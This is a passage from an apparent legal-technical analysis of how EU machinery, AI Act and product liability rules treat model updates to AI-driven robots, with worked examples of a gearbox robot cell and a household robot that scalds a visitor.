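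Machinery would have had to wait until August 2028 even if it had stayed in Section A, because the same amendment postponed the high-risk duties for Section A products from August 2027 to that date. The move to Section B is therefore not the main cause of the two-year wait. The more serious risk is that the Commission misses its deadline. In Section A, the duties would have applied automatically in August 2028, but in Section B no such duties apply until the Commission acts. This is a reasonable concern because the standards bodies missed their own deadlines.

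Safety bodies have been more cautious in their criticism. EUROGIP describes the aim as reorganising the duties without removing them, and says the effect will depend on what the European Commission writes. KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standards work, notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that legislators introduced the machinery change at short notice and that it stayed contentious for a long time.

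Companies still have to consult both laws under the new arrangement. The AI Act's test determines whether the new machinery requirements cover a system, and the two laws define "safety component" differently. A VLA model can be a safety component under the AI Act because its mistakes could hurt someone, but the Machinery Regulation's definition excludes it because the robot can't work without it.

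industriAll Europe has also warned that the change could let some high-impact uses of humanoids and other AI-driven machines escape stricter oversight. The concern is justified, but keeping machinery in Section A would not have solved it, because most of these robots' controllers fail the second condition in either section. If the Commission added general-purpose robots to the Machinery Regulation's list of riskier products, any controller that could hurt someone by failing would become high-risk, and the robot's maker would have to meet the new requirements on training data, human oversight and incident reports.

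## Changing the model after the robot is sold

Any new requirements on training data or human oversight would apply to the robot as its maker assessed it, but a year later the robot may be running a different model. The gearbox factory could keep the same checkpoint for as long as the arm lasts. With a newer one, though, the arm might drop fewer parts, or the update might fix a fault that nobody noticed during validation.

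Suppose the company that made the gearbox arm also supplies its VLA model, and four things change in the cell's second year. The arm maker sends out a new checkpoint. The integrator fine-tunes the model on 200 recordings of a new housing. The factory rewrites the standing prompt, the text the model receives with every instruction. A technician replaces the two-fingered gripper with a five-fingered hand. Whether somebody has to assess the cell again depends on which rules apply.

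### When a change makes a new machine

Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a change counts as a substantial modification only if it meets all four of these conditions. It must happen after the machine is on the market or in use. The manufacturer must not have foreseen or planned it. It must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. Addressing that danger must require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Anyone who makes such a change becomes the manufacturer of the changed machine and must assess whether it meets the regulation's requirements and sign a declaration that it does.

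The arm maker's new checkpoint is probably not a substantial modification, even if the arm behaves quite differently. The integrator is the manufacturer of the cell, so an update it allowed for in its technical file is a planned change, which doesn't count as a substantial modification. An unplanned update rarely counts either, because it rarely requires new guards. If the new checkpoint swings parts closer to the aisle, the scanner still stops the arm in time, because the integrator calculated the safety distance for the worst movement the arm could make.

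The result for fine-tuning is similar, although an integrator that retrains its own cell could also argue that it planned the change by deciding to make it. The Regulation doesn't specify when a change must be planned. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), quotes the Commission's general guide to EU product law, which refers to changes that the maker did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. Tying planning to that assessment is the better reading here too, because if deciding to make a change counted as planning it, a manufacturer could never substantially modify its own product.

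Importers and distributors face a much lower threshold. They count as the manufacturer if they modify a product in such a way that its compliance "might be affected", even if it doesn't need a new guard. A dealer who fine-tunes a robot's model before delivery could therefore take on the manufacturer's duties, while a consultant who makes the same change a week later might not.

Suppose the standing prompt tells the model to put parts from the furnace on a cooling rack, and the factory deletes that sentence because the rack is always full. The arm starts leaving hot parts among the finished ones, and a worker burns her hand. The deletion increased a risk, but the factory can reduce that risk again by restoring the sentence, so it doesn't need to add a guard. If only a temperature sensor connected to the safety controller would reduce the risk enough, the same deletion might count as a substantial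 modification. Whether a modification is substantial hardly matters in a private home, because people who modify their own machines for their own use don't become manufacturers.

Of the four changes, fitting a different hand is the most likely to count. Suppose the new hand is 12 centimetres longer than the gripper, and its weight reduces the arm's braking from 2.5 to 2 metres per second every second. At a speed of 1 metre per second, the required distance grows from 2.05 to 2.26 metres. Adding the hand's extra length, the integrator has to move the scanner's boundary out by 33 centimetres. That only changes a setting on an existing scanner, so it might not be enough to count. But the new hand can hold a knife, which the old gripper couldn't easily do. If the factory now needs a fence with a gate that stops the arm when it opens, someone has to connect the gate to the safety controller, and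 the factory becomes the manufacturer of the cell.

The hand may also be a regulated product itself. If it gives the robot a new function and is more than a tool, it counts as "interchangeable equipment", and the company that sells it must certify it.

### The AI Act and ISO 10218

Under the AI Act, a change to a high-risk AI system is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The definition does not mention guards. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that legislators did not change this definition in July. The requirements include accuracy and robustness, so an unplanned checkpoint that misreads instructions more often could easily qualify as a substantial change.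 CERRE also lists revised system prompts among the changes that may affect compliance.

Under the Act, changes to a system that keeps learning after sale don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, considered whether a provider could determine changes in advance by calculating a limit on how far fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour. They know of no technique for calculating such a limit and doubt that anyone will develop one soon.

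This definition doesn't currently apply to the gearbox cell, because its model isn't high-risk and most of the Act no longer applies directly to machinery. The articles that the European Union told the Commission to carry over into machinery law include Article 17, which requires procedures for managing modifications, but not Article 43, which contains the allowance for planned changes. Makers of person detectors that use machine learning will therefore need such procedures, even if machinery law keeps its own definition of a substantial modification.

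Fine-tuning is also unlikely to make the integrator responsible for the underlying general-purpose model. According to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), that can happen when the modification takes about a third of the computing power used for the original training. Training on 200 recordings takes a tiny fraction of that.

ISO 10218 is broader because Part 2 covers the whole application. On a natural reading, all four changes produce an application that the integrator hasn't validated, even if the integrator planned them. But some changes take much more work to validate than others. A new checkpoint doesn't change the scanner or speed limits, so the integrator mainly has to retest what the arm does with each part. A new hand changes the arm's weight and reach, so the integrator also has to measure the arm's stopping distance.

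| Change | Substantial under the Machinery Regulation? | Substantial under the AI Act's definition, if it applied? | Work under ISO 10218 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm maker's new checkpoint | Not if planned, and rarely otherwise | Not if planned; otherwise yes, if compliance suffers | Repeat the task tests |
| Integrator's fine-tuning | Not if planned, and rarely otherwise | Not if planned; otherwise yes, if compliance suffers | Assess the new part and repeat the task tests |
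| Factory's new standing prompt | Hardly ever | Yes, if unplanned and it affects compliance or purpose | Assess any new task and repeat the task tests |
| Different hand | Yes, if unplanned and it needs a new guard connected to the safety controller | Possibly, if the model becomes less reliable | Measure stopping, recalculate distances and force limits, repeat the task tests |

### Updates that don't count

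The condition about guards suits machines whose dangers come from moving parts. A saw fitted with a faster motor, for example, may need a better guard. But a fence does little about a box that the gearbox arm has left on the edge of a pallet. If a model starts doing this, the remedy is retraining or a shorter menu. The Regulation's definition is therefore least likely to cover semantic hazards, the hazards a new checkpoint can most easily create. Humanoids are a partial exception, because a checkpoint that makes a robot fall more often may require extra stability measures.

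EU law has a better approach for software. The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of digital products. According to CERRE, the main test of an update under the Commission's draft guidance on the act is whether it introduces new or greater risks that the original assessment did not anticipate.

An update can cause many more harmful mistakes across a fleet of robots without most owners noticing. Suppose a maker updates the model in 10,000 robots that each do 200 tasks a day, and the rate of harmful mistakes rises from one in ten million tasks to one in a million. Each robot would then make a harmful mistake about once in 14 years, so hardly any owner would see a difference. Across all the robots, harmful mistakes would rise from 73 to 730 a year.

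A manufacturer can also avoid the definition by describing its planned changes broadly. CERRE points out that AI providers have a strategic choice about how much to include in the initial assessment, and machinery manufacturers have the same choice. The gearbox integrator could write "periodic model updates" in its technical file and treat every later checkpoint as planned, because the Machinery Regulation doesn't say how specific a plan must be. The integrator would still have to correct a cell that it had reason to believe didn't comply, and tell the authorities if the cell was dangerous, but by then the new checkpoint would already be running.

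Older machines can stay outside the new rules in the same way. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) notes that machinery placed on the market before 20 January 2027 must comply with the 2006 Directive. A robot cell installed in 2026 could therefore run a model checkpoint from 2030 without having to meet the Regulation's rules on learning, unless somebody substantially modified the cell first.

An update may affect a component that nobody changed. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery, and two others use the score to advise on anaesthesia and set alarms on the ward. A routine update shifts the scores, so the other two systems receive inputs outside the range their makers tested. A robot with a separate planner could have the same problem. A new version of the planner might write "hot plate" where the old one wrote "stove", and the π0.5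 example shows that such a change in wording can matter a lot.

### Why regression testing is hard

After a change, engineers repeat old tests to check that what worked before still works, which is called regression testing. The Commission's guide allows them to skip tests of anything the change did not affect. This saves a lot of time on an ordinary machine, since a new relay in the light curtain has no effect on the gripper. Knowing which tests to skip is much harder when the change is to a learned model.

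Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Retain*, tested five open VLA models before and after fine-tuning, using the same 10,030 simulated attempts each time. The attempts varied the camera view, the robot's state, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the noise in the images or the layout of the objects. The researchers fine-tuned only the part of each model that processes images, in order to make it better at handling either new camera views or noisy images. These are the results for camera views, with changes in percentage points:

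| Model | Success with new camera views, before | After | Average change in the other six conditions | Worst change in any of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 55.2% | 94.5% | +1.4 | −2.8 |
| π0.5 | 70.7% | 92.7% | −0.3 | −3.9 |
| InternVLA-A1.5 | 80.8% | 83.4% | −5.2 | −12.4 |
| NORA-1.5 | 6.0% | 34.7% | −10.1 | −17.8 |
| X-VLA | 19.6% | 89.0% | −4.6 | −10.7 |

Every model improved on camera views but got worse at something else. Across both kinds of fine-tuning, success with reworded instructions fell in nine cases out of ten, by 3.7 points on average, even though the fine-tuning had not changed the parts of the models that process language. An integrator who skipped the language tests because only the image processing had changed would have missed this decline.

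Repeating the original tests would not have been enough either, because on the same tasks without variations, success fell by at most 3.8 points for every fine-tuned model except one version of NORA-1.5. Testers therefore have to cover conditions that seem unrelated to the change. Xu and colleagues measured failed tasks in simulation, so their results don't show whether the models became more dangerous.

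Developers have no reliable way to prevent these losses. Training on a broader mix of data improved overall results, but every model still got worse in at least one condition. Xu and colleagues also tried a method that keeps the model's internal representation of a scene close to the original. It turned X-VLA's average loss of 4.6 points into a gain of 1.2, but turned OpenVLA-OFT's gain of 1.4 into a loss of 23.1.

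Accuracy figures from training can be misleading. When Hochedel and Lalonde fine-tuned OpenVLA for their UR5e arm, its accuracy in predicting the training movements quickly reached 100%. The curves were similar when they replaced the camera images with black ones, so the model could apparently score well without using the images. The fine-tuned model's outputs also differed markedly from the original model's on checks the researchers had already validated.

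Detecting a rare danger takes far more trials than detecting a drop of several percentage points. Suppose an update doubles the rate of a dangerous mistake from one to two per thousand trials. A tester would need about 23,500 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. At one minute per trial, a single robot running nonstop would take about 16 days to test each version.

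A company that uses a model over the internet may not know when the model has changed and needs testing again. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a function written by a hosted language model passed every test one day and failed one the next, and attributes the failure to a silent change by the supplier. The test was small, and ordinary randomness in the model's answers could also explain a single failure. A robot builder that uses a hosted model for planning can't easily tell a silent change from randomness.

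### What the records have to show

Anyone who investigates an accident needs to know which version of the model was running. The Machinery Regulation requires a machine to be able to display which software it needs to operate safely. The machine must also collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration. A new checkpoint is a change to the software, and a rewritten standing prompt is arguably a change to the configuration, so the gearbox cell should record both.

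The five-year log is narrower, because it only has to list versions of safety software. The five years start with each upload. In the gearbox cell, the safety software belongs to the scanner and the speed monitor, so the log could leave out the VLA checkpoint. If the maker of the family's robot relies on trained refusals for safety, the checkpoint is probably safety software and would have to be listed.

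An investigator can't rerun a model from its version number alone, so makers should also keep the weights. A maker that replaced its model every 103 days, the interval between Gemini Robotics 2 and 2.5, would release about 18 versions in five years. If each had 7 billion weights, like OpenVLA, and stored each weight in two bytes, all 18 would take up about 250 gigabytes. The log exists only to show national authorities that the machine complies, so an injured person has to get evidence through liability law, which has its own rules on harmful updates.

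### Medical AI and planned changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows planned updates to medical AI under much stricter conditions. A company can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application to sell a device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes, their likely effects, and how the company would develop, validate and release them. If the FDA authorises the device with the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

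*Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) explains that the plan should contain a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test, and state when and how widely the company will release them. For example, the maker of software that finds fractures in X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner, and release the new version only if it still finds 95% of the fractures in a fixed set of images. The guidance also sets out when a change still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

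A similar plan for the gearbox cell could allow retraining on new housings of up to 12 kg, with the same gripper and menu. The integrator would have to reject any checkpoint that did worse than a stated limit when testers reworded the instructions or moved the camera. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a similar limit for a driving model. Four rounds of retraining without the original data raised the model's score on the target scenarios from 0.390 to 0.796, but its error on the original tasks rose by 41.3%. When half the training data was original, the score still reached 0.767 and the error rose by only 4.3%, within the researchers' 10% limit.

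A limit on average error is too weak for a robot, because a rare and dangerous mistake could become more common without changing the average much. A robot's change control plan would need a separate limit for each serious hazard and more physical testing than a medical plan. The X-ray company can run every new version on the same images, but replayed recordings are a poor test of a model that moves an arm. Change control plans would therefore work sooner for person detectors than for VLA models.

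They would also need an outside reviewer. The FDA reviews a company's plan before the device goes on sale, whereas the gearbox integrator certifies its own cell and would approve its own plan. The EU already gives manufacturers the main benefit of an FDA plan, since planned changes don't count as substantial, but it doesn't impose the FDA's conditions. The Commission could narrow this gap in its guide to the Machinery Regulation by advising that a change counts as planned only if the technical file states what will change, how the manufacturer will test it and which results would stop the release.

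### Driverless cars and software recalls

Recalls deal with faults that testing missed. In the United States, a carmaker that finds a safety defect must notify the federal road safety regulator and fix the cars for free. The fix can be a software download. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, issued its first recall in February 2024, after two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same badly towed pickup truck within minutes. Both cars misjudged how the truck would move, as one would expect from cars running the same software. Waymo had finished updating its fleet about a month before it announced the recall.

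On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country but kept its cars running on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). By the end of the month it had also issued two recalls, one of which had no fix yet, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). When there is no fix, the company has to limit what the cars do, and Waymo can do that quickly because it operates them itself.

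A company that sells robots has less control. Some of its robots will be offline, and others will have different hands, new standing prompts or checkpoints that an integrator has fine-tuned. A fix that works on the maker's own version might make a modified robot worse, as fine-tuning did in *VLA-Retain*. A recall system for robots would therefore need a register of each robot's checkpoint and hands, and a safe way to remotely switch off a single task, such as handling hot pans. The Machinery Regulation defines a recall as getting the product back from its user, but the manufacturer's broader duty to take corrective action can cover a software fix.

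Regulators would also need to hear about near misses. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the freeway incidents, but one car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles. If the family's robot puts a pan of boiling water within a toddler's reach and a parent moves it in time, the maker will probably never find out unless the family reports it or has agreed to share the robot's recordings.

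## An injury claim under the new EU Product Liability Directive

Suppose a friend visits the family in the spring of 2028. Her host asks the robot for tea and tells it to hurry. The robot carries a full mug across the kitchen faster than usual and brakes hard beside her chair, and the tea scalds her leg. She needs a skin graft and misses six weeks of work. A German company built the robot and sells it under its own name, and an American company supplies the VLA model. The American company had sent out a new checkpoint the night before the accident, with the German company's approval.

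Her claim depends on the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 directive and keeps strict liability. Member states must write it into national law, so she would sue under one of those laws. The new rules cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. If the German company had supplied the family's robot a month earlier, the 1985 rules would apply even in 2028, unless the update was a substantial modification, which updates rarely are. Under the 1985 rules, a maker can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it first supplied the product, so the company could blame the update and might pay nothing.

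The visitor can claim even though she didn't buy the robot. The Directive covers her injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and the financial losses that follow from it, such as lost wages. Whether she can also get money for pain depends on national law. She can also claim for property the tea ruins, such as her jacket or a laptop she uses for both work and leisure, but not for a laptop she uses only for work.

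### Software as a product

A VLA model sold alone is almost certainly a product under the Directive, which includes software in its definition of a product, though it is probably not one under the Machinery Regulation. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lists AI systems as software and treats their providers as manufacturers. Software counts as a product whether it runs on the robot or on a distant server.

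The American company could argue that model weights are only numbers and so fall under the preamble's exclusion of "information" such as e-books and bare source code. The argument is weak because weights control a machine when a computer runs them, whereas an e-book only informs its reader. The visitor could also treat the model as a component of the robot, since a component can be any item, "tangible or intangible".

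If the robot uses an online planner such as ER 2, the planner is probably a "related service", a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions. The preamble's examples include a voice assistant that controls other products. Related services count as components when they are within the manufacturer's control. Internet access doesn't count as a component, but a robot that becomes dangerous when the connection drops could be defective.

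### Was the robot defective?

A court has to decide whether the robot was as safe as the public has a right to expect, or as the law requires. It must consider all the circumstances, including how people can be expected to use the product. It is easily foreseeable that someone will tell a robot to hurry. Foreseeable use also includes some misuse, such as misuse by children and distracted users. A line in the manual about spilled drinks would do little to help the German company's defence, because a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

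The court also has to consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale. Suppose the robot had learned over several months that the family likes quick service, and had gradually sped up. According to the European Parliament and Council, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The company therefore couldn't avoid liability by arguing that the robot learned to move faster on its own.

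The company's best argument may be that people spill tea too. Its robots might scald someone once in 200,000 servings, less often than human hosts do. The Directive has no rule for judging a product that is safe nearly all the time. A court can compare a kettle with a cracked handle to other kettles of the same model. That comparison doesn't help here, because every robot running this checkpoint has the same weights and the occasional spill comes from the design.

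The comparison with people is still not very persuasive, because a simple precaution was available. Tsai and colleagues reported a controller that allows for the liquid's movement and prevented most of the tilting by stopping slightly more slowly. EU law doesn't require the visitor to propose a better design, but pointing to a simple one helps show what the public can expect from a robot that serves tea. The company would have a stronger case if nobody knew how to prevent the mistake.

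If the company corrects the model a week later, the correction alone doesn't prove that the old version was defective. A recall is evidence of a defect but doesn't create a presumption of one. An earlier judgment could help the visitor more, since a court may find a product defective for belonging to the same production series as one already proven defective. Claimants will probably argue that all robots running the same checkpoint form a series. That seems reasonable when the bodies and standing prompts are also the same, but much less so when an integrator has fine-tuned the model or fitted different hands.

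### When the safety rules are vague

The visitor gets a presumption of defect if she shows that the robot broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury. Showing that it departed from ISO 13482 wouldn't be enough, because standards are voluntary. If the robot counts as machinery, she could rely on the Machinery Regulation's rule that errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations. But she would have to persuade the court that braking hard with a full mug was such an error. If the law set a limit on acceleration with hot liquids, she could show a breach by comparing the robot's movement data with that limit.

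Missing standards also create problems for the maker. CMS's *Physical AI*, a law firm's article, points out that the Official Journal hasn't yet cited the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, so an integrator who follows it gets no presumption of conformity. A maker can escape liability if it proves that complying with legal requirements caused the defect, but no law required this robot to brake hard.

The visitor can still argue that the robot was less safe than people have a right to expect, so weak standards don't defeat her claim. But they leave both sides needing experts to argue about what a reasonable limit would have been. This probably hurts her more, because she has only one claim, while the company can spread the cost of its experts over many cases.

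### Choosing whom to sue

The German company is liable for the whole robot, including a defective model that it built in or allowed somebody else to supply. The American company is also liable if its model was defective and made the robot defective. Because the American company is outside the EU, the visitor can instead claim against the model's importer or the company's authorised representative, if it has one. The shop that sold the robot is liable only if no manufacturer, importer or other responsible firm in the EU can be found and the shop fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the visitor's request.

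The visitor could win against the German company without knowing whether the fault lay in the model, the arm's controller or the way they worked together. This makes the long supply chains behind VLA models much less of an obstacle. She may still want to sue both companies, because the Directive requires defendants to disclose evidence but leaves disclosure by anyone else to national law.

The visitor would have a harder case if the family had installed another company's model themselves. The directive explains that a manufacturer doesn't consent to a component merely by making it technically possible to connect one, recommending certain brands or not forbidding the connection. The German company could argue that the model was outside its control, and the visitor might have to claim against the model's maker. But if the robot would have braked dangerously with any model, the robot itself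 could be defective.

### Getting the robot's records

To obtain evidence, the visitor has to start a case and present enough facts to make her claim plausible. Her burn, the host's account and the timing of the update should be enough. The court can then order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, such as the instruction the robot received, its motor data, the test results for both checkpoints and reports of other spills. It can also require them to compile the material and explain it clearly, so it could ask for a table of spill reports from before and after the update. The Directive doesn't clearly allow a court to order new experiments, such as having the old checkpoint serve a thousand cups.

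The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for instance by limiting access to a few people. The German industry federation BDI says the new rules disadvantage industry and risk abusive claims, and it wants courts to interpret them narrowly and protect trade secrets better (Bundestag Lobbyregister, 2026). The concern about secrets is reasonable for a checkpoint, which is valuable and easy to copy, but a court could have an expert test it on the company's premises. The risk of abusive claims seems smaller, since a claimant has to show a plausible case before the court orders disclosure.

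If the motor data survives, part of the proof is simple physics. When a robot brakes steadily at a rate a, the surface of the tea tilts by an angle θ, where

tan θ = a/g

and g is the acceleration due to gravity. In a mug 8 centimetres wide, filled to 1 centimetre below the rim, the tea reaches the rim when a is about 2.5 metres per second every second. (Sloshing would make it spill sooner.) If the records show that the robot braked at 4, the tea would have risen by 1.6 centimetres on one side. An expert could explain the spill without examining the model's weights.

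However, a company can disclose only the evidence it has. The Machinery Regulation doesn't clearly require a robot to record what its task controller does, so the German company may lawfully have kept no motor data or images. The Directive's preamble allows courts to presume that a product is defective if it can't keep a log that the law requires, but this doesn't help the visitor if the law requires no such log.

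### What the court can presume

The burden of proof is on the visitor, but the Directive contains five presumptions that can help her, and the companies may try to rebut any of them:

| What the court presumes | What the visitor has to show | How much it helps with the tea |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence it had to disclose | Only if the evidence exists |
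| Defect | The robot broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent such injuries | Little, while the requirements are vague |
| Defect | An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the harm | A lot if the robot threw the tea, less if it spilled while hurrying |
| Causal link | The robot was defective, and the injury is typical of that defect | A lot, since burns are typical of spilled tea |
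| Defect, causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and what she needs to prove is likely | Probably the most, if the records don't settle the matter |

The last presumption is the most important for learned models. The European Parliament and Council give machine learning as an example of the complexity that can make proof excessively difficult. The visitor doesn't have to explain how the model works, or even how its workings make her case harder to prove. She must still show that a defect or a causal link is "likely", which the Directive doesn't define. Courts in many member states normally demand a high degree of probability, so this test should be easier to meet.

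Statistics can partly answer whether the update caused the spill. Suppose robots spilled a hot drink once in 20,000 servings before the update and once in 5,000 after it. One in four spills after the update would then have happened anyway, so there is a 75% chance that the update caused this one. If the rate had risen only to one in 15,000, the chance would be 25%. The German company could use that lower figure to rebut the causal link. Since the company is liable for both checkpoints, the visitor could reply that the old one was defective too. The update's role may therefore matter more when the two companies argue about who should pay.

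### An action nobody can reproduce

Now suppose the robot had moved at its normal speed, stopped gently, and then tipped the mug over her leg for no apparent reason. The company repeats the scene 1,000 times, and the robot never tips the mug again. The original camera images no longer exist, and many VLA models use random numbers to generate movements, so even identical images could produce a different movement.

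The presumptions help the visitor here. The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use, and a robot that pours tea over a visitor is similar. The visitor doesn't have to explain the spill or reproduce it. The company's 1,000 clean repetitions are weak evidence. They show only, with 95% confidence, that the robot spills tea on someone in fewer than about 0.3% of servings. If 10,000 robots each served two hot drinks a day, a failure rate just below that would still mean nearly 60 spills a day.

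The presumptions help less when the two sides disagree about what happened. Suppose the visitor reached for the mug just as the robot let go. She says the robot released it too early, and the company says she knocked it. The presumptions concern the defect and its link to the injury, so she still has to prove the facts behind them. Without a recording, a court may conclude that an ordinary accident is as likely as a defect. The same problem arises if the robot leaves the mug near the edge of a table and the mug falls ten minutes later with nobody watching.

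Requiring robots to record the instruction, the checkpoint, their movements and perhaps the last 30 seconds of video would solve much of this. If a robot wasn't equipped to do so, the court hearing the visitor's claim would presume that the robot was defective. The recordings would also protect makers from claims by people who knocked the mug themselves. They would intrude on privacy much less than storing a year of images, because the robot could delete each recording unless someone reported an accident.

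### Updates and other defences

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it placed the product on the market. The directive removes this defence for defects caused by software or updates within the manufacturer's control. The new checkpoint was within the German company's control because the company approved it, even though the American company made it. The German company therefore cannot escape liability by showing that the robot behaved well on the day of sale.

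A manufacturer may also be liable for failing to send an update needed to keep the robot safe. The Directive doesn't directly require anyone to provide updates. But if the company can still send them, learns that the robot spills hot drinks and does nothing, it can't defend itself by arguing that the robot was safe when new. If the family refuses to install a safety update, the missing update is outside the company's control, but the company would still be liable if the robot was already defective when the family bought it.

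Claims normally expire ten years after the company places the robot on the market, and an ordinary update doesn't restart that period. If the company supplied the robot in June 2027 and a faulty update injured somebody in July 2037, the injured person would be too late to claim. Within the ten years, an injured person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and who was responsible.

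Either company could also try the development risk defence, under which a firm isn't liable if scientific and technical knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect. Courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so it doesn't matter what the firm itself knew. The relevant time includes any period after the sale when the manufacturer still controls the product, so research published in that period can count against the manufacturer. The defence would almost certainly fail for the hard braking, because published tests already show how liquids tilt when a robot stops.

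The defence is more plausible if the robot stopped gently and then inexplicably poured. The companies could argue that no known method can find every input that makes a neural network misbehave. The visitor could answer that everybody knows these models occasionally make bad mistakes, and that more testing might have found this one. She probably has the better argument, because a test that is too expensive is different from one that science doesn't yet know how to do. If courts accepted the companies' view, the defence could cover almost any rare mistake by a learned model.

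The American company can also avoid liability through a defence available only to component makers, by proving that the defect came from the robot's design or from the German company's instructions. For example, the German company might have written a standing prompt that put speed first, or used the model without a limit on acceleration. Google DeepMind's ban on using ER 2 for safety-critical work could support this kind of defence, since a supplier can say that the robot maker used its model for a purpose it wasn't designed for. The ban can't directly limit Google's liability to an injured person, because the Directive makes such terms ineffective against that person.

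### Who told the robot to hurry?

The visitor's own fault can reduce her compensation or remove it entirely. Somebody else's actions can't, as long as the robot was defective. The same words can therefore have different effects depending on who says them:

| Who acts | What happens | Likely effect on the visitor's compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Her host | Tells the robot to hurry up | None |
| The visitor | Tells the robot to hurry up | Probably none, because this is ordinary use |
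| The visitor | Overrides a clear warning that the mug is too full to carry quickly | A reduction, possibly a large one |
| Her young child | Keeps telling the robot to go faster | Depends on how national law treats a child's fault and a parent's responsibility |
| A hacker | Uses a security flaw to make the robot speed up | None, if the flaw made the robot defective |

An ordinary request from the visitor shouldn't count as fault just because it came before the accident. Overriding a warning could count as fault, at least if she understood it. The warning would have to be specific, since people will learn to ignore a robot that warns them about every cup.

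When a third party gives a malicious instruction, the main dispute will be whether the robot was defective. If another guest tells the robot to pour tea on the visitor and it obeys, she will argue that the public can expect a robot to refuse. The company will argue that the guest used the robot as a weapon. She has a good case if the guest gave the instruction in plain words, because the maker already needs the robot to refuse similar requests made by mistake. Her case is weaker if the guest spent a week finding an obscure phrase that defeated good safeguards.

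The host could still have to pay for giving the instruction. The Directive leaves to national law both negligence claims and a company's right to recover part of the compensation from someone else who contributed to the injury. A host who only said "hurry up" was probably not careless, but might have been if they had already seen the robot spill tea twice that morning.

### Dividing the bill between the companies

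If both companies are liable, each is liable for the full amount. If the court awards €60,000, the visitor can collect all of it from the German company, which can then try to recover a share from the American one. This protects her if one of them goes bankrupt or is hard to sue.

National law and the contract between the companies determine how they divide the €60,000. The German company would want to show that the new checkpoint caused the spill, and the American company would want to show that the robot should have limited its own acceleration. The presumptions help people who claim compensation for an injury, but the Directive doesn't extend them to this dispute between the companies. The German company could therefore lose to the visitor because the court presumed a defect, then fail to prove that the defect was in the model. This gives a robot maker another reason to secure failure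 data and access to old checkpoints in the supply contract.

A robot maker can also agree in advance not to recover anything from a small software supplier. Such an agreement is valid if the supplier, counted together with its partner and linked companies, was a small or micro enterprise when it placed the software on the market. A start-up with 20 employees could qualify, but a small subsidiary of Google couldn't. The agreement binds only the two companies, so the visitor's rights stay the same.

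The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the German company had built its robot on a model that university researchers released in this way, the company would be liable for the model's defects and the researchers would not. The company would also have nobody from whom to recover any compensation it paid.

Some models that people can download for free are not exempt. The preamble describes free and open-source software as software that anyone can use, change and share, and a model licence that forbids commercial use doesn't fit this description. The exemption also doesn't apply if the developer charges for the software, or asks for personal data and uses it for more than improving the software's security or compatibility. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company that gives away its weights to attract customers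 for a paid service. This looks like a commercial activity, but no court has decided the question yet.

### National laws in December 2026

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the new rules, and many will miss the deadline. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other states had drafts, seven had taken only first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

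Germany has since adopted its law, which appeared in the official gazette on 27 October, according to digitalhandwerk.rocks' *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). On 4 December, Austria had a ministry draft but no government bill before parliament. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee on 19 November backed a bill that would take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026).

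If a country implements the Directive late, an injured person might have to rely on its old liability rules, because a directive generally doesn't bind private companies until national law implements it. The court would have to interpret those rules in line with the Directive as far as possible, but it might not be able to add a presumption that they don't contain.

National laws will also differ, although the Directive allows few exceptions. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that the Finnish and Swedish drafts dropped "excessive" from the test of excessive difficulty, which could make the most useful presumption easier for claimants to get. Finland is also excluding the development risk defence, as the Directive permits, so the companies might be unable to use their best argument if the inexplicable pour happened in Helsinki. Germany is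 keeping that defence for robots. Reed Smith questions whether member states may change the wording on difficulty, and the courts may have to decide.

### The dispute over the AI Liability Directive

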